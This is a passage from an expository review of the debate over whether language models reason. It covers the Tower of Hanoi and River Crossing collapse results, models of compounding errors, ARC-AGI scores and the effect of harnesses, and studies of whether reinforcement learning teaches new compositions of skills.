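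As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so that the models only had to carry it out, they failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the results as proof that even reasoning models fail to "reason beyond the distribution reliably".

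### The replies and Apple's revision

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. He pointed out that a Hanoi solution can exceed the number of tokens a model may write. Some models had stopped partway through a long list of moves and explained that they did so "to avoid making this too long". Some of the River Crossing puzzles also had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule, which is that $N$ pairs can cross in a boat for $k$ people only if

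$$k \ge 4 \quad\text{or}\quad N \le 2k-1.$$

A boat for three can take five pairs across but not six, and the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing with six or more pairs.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this. Their revised paper drops the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move supports the 12-disk cutoff, because a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens with 12 disks and about 82,000 with 13, and the models could write at most 64,000.

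The main finding still holds after the revision. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and the list of moves for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens. The models also made illegal moves rather than simply stopping early. In the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. The models mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used eight disks or fewer to avoid the argument about token limits, and found the same kind of collapse.

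Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and nearly all of their programs were right. He acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. More trials would not settle much, because the program is in many textbooks and a model could reproduce it from memory. The dispute is about whether models can carry out a procedure a thousand times, which is different from knowing it well enough to write it down.

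### A sudden collapse from small errors

A sharp drop in accuracy looks like the edge of a template. But suppose that a model has the right procedure and gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the whole puzzle is then

$$P = p^{\,2^n-1}.$$

| Disks | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% of moves right | 99.99% of moves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
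| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

The percentages in the left-hand column look much like the collapse Apple reported, although the model is the same at ten disks as at five. The drop is sudden because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. This also explains why providing the algorithm didn't help. If the models already had the algorithm and were making mistakes in carrying it out, another copy in the prompt wouldn't prevent those mistakes.

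Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed this idea further. They propose that attention is slightly inaccurate, especially when the text contains many similar tokens, and that the inaccuracies add up until the wrong token wins. Independent errors did not fit their data well, so they derived a formula in which errors are linked. It has two parameters. One is a noise rate $r$, and the other is the number of directions in which the output vector can plausibly go wrong. When there are two such directions, the accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

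$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

Accuracy stays close to 100% while $rc^2$ is small, then falls as it grows. The researchers tested the general formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted most tasks well, with some systematic deviations, and failed completely on one. They present it as an alternative to the claim that reasoning collapses, though they admit some errors came from models switching between algorithms.

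A good fit to accuracy doesn't prove that attention causes the errors, since other sources of noise could produce a similar curve. But the work does show that a steep drop in accuracy is weak evidence against a stored procedure. This is a problem for the argument in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. The researchers expected algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to collapse abruptly, and they report abrupt collapses, often of more than 50 percentage points. But by the formula their paper gives for the Tower of Hanoi, $p^{\,2^n-1}$, carrying out an algorithm with occasional slips would normally produce an abrupt collapse too. Their finding that success in one family of puzzles did not carry over to others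 is harder to explain by noise alone.

River Crossing is also hard to explain this way. At 99% accuracy per move, a model should solve an 11-move puzzle about 90% of the time. To fail 95% of the time, it would have to get nearly one move in four wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on a five-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet failed River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that solutions to larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online. If so, the model had a well-practised routine for Hanoi but no adequate one for River Crossing, as Chollet would expect. But River Crossing also requires more search, because the player must choose between many possible boatloads, while a simple rule gives each move of an optimal Hanoi solution.

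### One move at a time

If a model knows the right move but makes slips over a long solution, it should do much better when it handles each move separately. *LEAD* (2026) describes a way to test this. The prompt contains the optimal strategy, and the model writes down each move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell whether it chose the wrong move or recorded the result incorrectly. In one version, the model sees only the current position and produces the next move and position, so it has no long history to attend to.

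*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied the same principle to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the language model dealt with a single move, and the system chose among several answers by voting. If errors are rare and differ from call to call, voting removes almost all of them. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake, whereas reasoning models had failed on much smaller versions.

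In that system, the prompt supplied the strategy, and ordinary software supplied the loop, the record of the current position and the vote, so the language model did not solve the puzzle alone. But the experiment does show that the model had a step it could apply to any position, however far into the puzzle. Under the third and fourth views, training can store that part of a procedure.

Help with tracking the position is not always enough. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* also let a model make moves in a simulated puzzle and see the result of each, but this didn't delay the collapse. The model had to find its own strategy, so a likely reason for the difference is that it sometimes chose the same wrong move on every call, which voting can't correct.

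### Puzzles meant to be new

Longer puzzles and altered riddles are variations on familiar problems. Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, are harder to memorise, because each is meant to have its own rule and ARC Prize does not publish the puzzles it uses for official scores.

ARC Prize found that programs from a 2020 competition could together solve about half of the first version's hidden puzzles, mostly by trying large numbers of simple operations. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, leaves out puzzles that can be solved this way and includes more in which several rules interact or one rule depends on context. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all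 of the games.

ARC Prize's published scores show how fast models caught up.

| Test | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% |

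The last two scores come from the same model on the same day. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what stays in the model's context during the game. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so ARC Prize uses it for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its maker's features for managing context, and GPT-6 Astra used the ones OpenAI designed. The 62.7% was apparently still the highest Standard score in early October 2026.

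The model scored 37 points higher with one harness than with the other, although its weights were identical. It must therefore have been able to do most of what the games missing from the lower score required, but it needed better help keeping track of what it had found out. Nadgir and colleagues' small models similarly depended on restating an equation. A score on a long interactive task therefore measures the model and its record-keeping together.

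### What a high score leaves open

These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models fail on any problem for which they have no ready-made solution. They are consistent with Chollet's amended view, in which a reasoning model builds a new program by searching in its chain of thought, with the view that training leaves general operations in the weights, and with the view that a model strings together short familiar steps.

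It is also hard to say how new a hidden puzzle is to a model that has practised on thousands of others. Companies can train on the public puzzles and generate many more like them, though they probably could not cover every possibility. A million practice puzzles, each using a different chain of four operations, would cover about 0.2% of the 506 million chains that 150 operations allow. But the designers choose rules that people find natural, which are a tiny and rather predictable share of these chains. A model could have learned which combinations people tend to find natural. That would be a useful higher-order pattern, though it would not help much with other rules.

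To settle this, researchers would have to look inside the models that achieve these scores, which outsiders can't do. Most of the detailed evidence about mechanisms comes from models that would do badly on ARC-AGI-3.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Another approach is to compare a reasoning model with the base model it came from. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to combine operations in ways it could not before, or it might only make the model more likely to choose good solutions that it could already produce occasionally.

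Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second answer. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

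The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. This happened on mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves each problem 99.4% of the time, while the trained model still solves only one of them. Yue and colleagues observed a similar pattern during training. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts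 fell.

They also checked that the base models weren't just guessing. They read a base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K questions that it rarely got right, and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them. In a check on only two problems, the base model also gave high probability to solutions written by the trained model. In distillation, by contrast, a model that imitated a stronger model's reasoning could solve more problems than its base model at any number of attempts. Venhoff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about distillation by a different method.

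A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so in a weak sense every solution is already in the base model. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the number of attempts to what someone could actually run, at most a couple of thousand. But that makes the result depend on how long the problems are. Suppose a problem requires eight correct choices in a row. A base model that makes each choice correctly 10% of the time will solve it once in 100 million attempts. If training raises this to 90% per choice, the model will solve the problem 43% of the time. The base model could already make each choice correctly some of the time, but it seems perverse to deny that the trained model can do something new.

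### From two functions to a composition

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and first taught a model to apply each function on its own. Since the names and functions were new, the model could not have practised combining them in pretraining. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers to problems that applied one function to the result of another.

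The model learned to solve combinations that were not in its training problems, including ones with more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different kind of task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Neither ordinary next-token training on the same data nor reinforcement learning on single functions had this effect. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Yue's group found nothing new because its base models could already solve most of the test problems given enough attempts, which left little to learn.

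The comparison in *The Illusion of Thinking* is consistent with this. Shojaee and colleagues also gave ordinary and reasoning models many attempts with equal token budgets. The ordinary models could match the reasoning models on an established mathematics benchmark, but not on medium-sized puzzles.

Later experiments suggest that the positive result depends on the model's earlier training. *Select and Improve* (2026) chained together small problems in finite-field arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. If the model's earlier training had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without them, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper says this is in tension with the findings of Yuan's group.

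Part of the explanation is probably that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes gets right. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts per problem and a success rate of one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of problems provide a useful training signal. Yuan and colleagues rewarded chains of two, which a model may occasionally get right by luck. *Select and Improve* started its reinforcement learning with chains of at least three, where lucky successes would be much rarer.

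In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but mostly failed problems that required two of those skills together. Their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills did not reliably teach a model to combine them.

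These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can add new combinations when the training problems require combining and the model succeeds at it at least occasionally. Otherwise, it mostly selects among combinations the model can already produce. Having the parts was also not enough for small networks trained on facts, which used a fact as the second step only if training had required facts of that kind to come second.

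Selecting a suitable reasoning structure can still improve performance substantially. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 170,000 reasoning traces from 17 models, along with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. The models mostly worked forward from the given facts, while people more often checked their own progress and broke problems into nested parts. Prompts that laid out a structure common in successful traces improved the models' performance on complex problems by up to 60%, without any change to the weights. Written traces are an unreliable guide to what a model computes, but the models' answers did improve.

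### A catalogue of failures and an open problem

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a review by researchers at Caltech and Stanford, collects many kinds of failure. Some seem to come from the way language models are built, some are confined to particular subjects, and others appear only when a question is changed slightly, as the riddles were. The review aims to organise scattered findings so that developers can learn from them, and doesn't try to settle whether models reason as people do.

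In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus draws a stronger conclusion from the review. He has argued since at least 2012 that deep learning lacks a natural way to make logical inferences, and he reads the review as a sign that close to a trillion dollars of investment has not fixed this. He thinks the industry should look for alternatives to language models.

The review supports his claim that failures are widespread. It is weaker support for the claim that little has changed, because it catalogues failures and leaves out successes, so it can't show how often a current model fails. Some of the best-known failures also disappeared in later models. For example, GPT-4o had trouble with multiplication beyond four digits, a problem largely fixed in o1.

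The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with his pessimism. The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the maximum number of pairs among $n$ points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. When OpenAI's model solved it in May, there was no existing solution to retrieve. Quanta Magazine contrasts this success, and the gold medals that reasoning models had won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Apple's report of a complete collapse on simple puzzles, and describes a sense of whiplash.

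The two kinds of result are compatible, though. A proof has to be correct throughout, but it may need only a few unusual steps, and a model can find one by trying many ideas and checking them. A ten-disk Hanoi puzzle requires 1,023 moves without a mistake, but no ideas. A system could be very good at finding proofs and poor at carrying out long sequences of moves. The proof might also combine known techniques in a new way. That would be evidence against the model relying on a store of finished answers, but it could still have used templates for the individual steps.
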